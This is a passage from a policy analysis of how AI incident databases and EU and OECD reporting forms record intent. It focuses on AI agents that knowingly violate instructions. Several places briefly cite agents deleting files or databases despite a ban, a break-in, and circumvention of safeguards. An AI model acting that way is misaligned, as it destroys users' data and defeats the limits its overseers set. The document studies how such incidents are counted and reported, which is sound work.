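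Adding five fields to a database of 1,600 incidents would require 8,000 extra answers, or 16,000 if two people code every incident independently. Most of that work would be wasted on incidents without an agent, so the database could limit questions 2 to 6 to entries with the "AI agent systems" tag. If 100 entries had the tag (an assumed number), each coder would give at most 500 extra answers, and fewer in practice because a "no" to question 2 ends the list. A language model could produce these answers for little money, but people would still have to find the evidence.

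The MIT AI Risk Initiative has suggested a different change for future work, in which the model would score the relevance of every category instead of choosing one. The hotel deletion could then score highly for both "intentional" and "unintentional". This would be better than forcing a choice, but a reader couldn't tell from the scores whether the agent and the company had different expectations or the classifier was unsure of the facts.

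### What official reporting forms contain

Neither the OECD framework nor the two European Union (EU) forms for serious incidents have a field for the system's own intent.

The OECD framework makes it hard to count intentional cases even when the intent is a person's, because "overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single option on its list of ways an AI system can relate to an incident. That option covers both a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI tool and someone who uses face recognition to watch people without their consent. Reporters can explain the difference only in the text box. They can select more than one option, so for the hotel case they might choose "direct cause" for the agent and "human error" for the company, since human error includes incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring. Those choices would record that responsibility was shared, but not that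 the agent broke a ban.

The European Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has tick boxes for the kind of harm and free-text fields for what went wrong, the likely causality and the root causes. A company could mention in those fields that the system broke an instruction, but nothing prompts it to. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports.

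The European Commission published a separate form for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, the category for the most capable models, on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). This form is closer to a record of facts. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine required items, including a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any circumvention of safeguards. If a developer answered fully, its report on a knowing violation should contain both the ban and the agent's restatement of it.

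| Form | Intent field | Where a knowing violation could appear |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Only for misuse by people, combined with overreliance | Incident description and other free text |
| EU draft form, high-risk systems | None | Free text on what went wrong and root causes |
| EU form, general-purpose models | None | Root cause analysis, through inputs, outputs and circumvented safeguards |

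Developers must keep the documentation behind the general-purpose form for at least five years, according to act legal. That is much longer than the 30 days Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs in 2025. But the reports go to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, so coders at a public database could use them only if somebody released them.

The high-risk form also includes a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system failed or caused the incident. A regulator can evidently collect facts about a system's conduct before deciding who is responsible. This weakens the argument that recording such conduct must shift the blame.

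Information can also flow from databases to official reports. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must monitor incident databases, among other sources, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains. A company would presumably read the reports behind any relevant entry it found, but it might use the codes to decide which entries to open.

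A related question is whether everyone should use the same intent field. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions of an incident, which governments will eventually have to reconcile, and taxonomies, which can differ. Definitions determine legal duties, so inconsistent ones cause friction between jurisdictions. Taxonomies address different aspects of an incident, and a database can use several at once.

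For intent, this suggests that the term "deceptive techniques" in SB 53 needs a settled meaning, because a reporting duty depends on it. A research database doesn't need one, and can have one field for human purpose and others for an agent's conduct, provided that the fields have different names. Taxonomies currently use "intent" for three different questions, about expectation, purpose and goals. Giving these questions distinct names would help more than agreeing on one definition of intent.

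### How much a chart would change

The MIT incident tracker offers a ready-made chart of the proportions of intentional and unintentional incidents since 2015. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that *Time* magazine and the Red Cross and Red Crescent's 2026 *World Disasters Report* have used the tracker's outputs to describe incident trends. The initiative doesn't specify which outputs they used, so the intent figures may not be among them.

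The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes about half of the tracker's roughly 1,600 incidents as intentional. Changing that share on the chart by one percentage point would require recoding 16 incidents.

Nobody has counted the knowing violations in the tracker, and the published totals give only a loose upper limit on their effect on the share of incidents coded as intentional. In the older set of 988 incidents, 261 belong to the system-safety domain. If the classifier had put every knowing violation there and coded them all as unintentional, recoding them could raise the intentional share from 42% to at most 69%. The actual increase must be far smaller, since most incidents in that domain are ordinary failures.

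Counts of known agent incidents give a more realistic range. The AIID has at least seven candidates: the Replit deletion, the Gemini file deletion, the Hugging Face break-in, the three incidents in Anthropic's tests and the chip-design server. Recoding all seven from "unintentional" to "intentional" would raise the tracker's share from 50% to 50.4%, although several of them probably aren't knowing violations. Recoding all 44 incidents in METR's catalogue as well, as if the tracker already contained them, would bring the total to 51 and the share to 53.2%. This estimate is generous, because 18 of METR's cases come from its own tests and most of the 44 have probably never been in the AIID.

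If the classifier has already coded some of these incidents as intentional, a rule that reserves intent for people would move them out of that category. Either way, the 51 disputed incidents can make the shares under the two rules differ by at most 3.2 percentage points. A difference that small would be hard to see on the chart, and the classifier's errors could easily be larger.

A chart limited to incidents caused by AI systems would change more. The older set has at least 127 incidents coded "AI, intentional", and recoding 44 more would raise that minimum by about a third, to 171. The same change would raise the intentional share of all 988 incidents by only 4.5 points. Each recoded incident also matters more in a chart of a short period. Among the 148 incidents that the AIID's editors added between May and July 2026, each one recoded would shift the share by 0.7 points.

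The choice of rule would matter much more if databases began to accept incidents from shared transcripts. Suppose the tracker added all 698 incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, ignoring the few it may already include. The intentional share would fall to 35% if all of them were coded as unintentional and rise to 65% if all were coded as intentional. The realistic gap is smaller because some of the 698 look like misunderstandings and most rest on moderate evidence. If the tracker added only the 30 with the best evidence scores, the two rules would give 49% and 51%.
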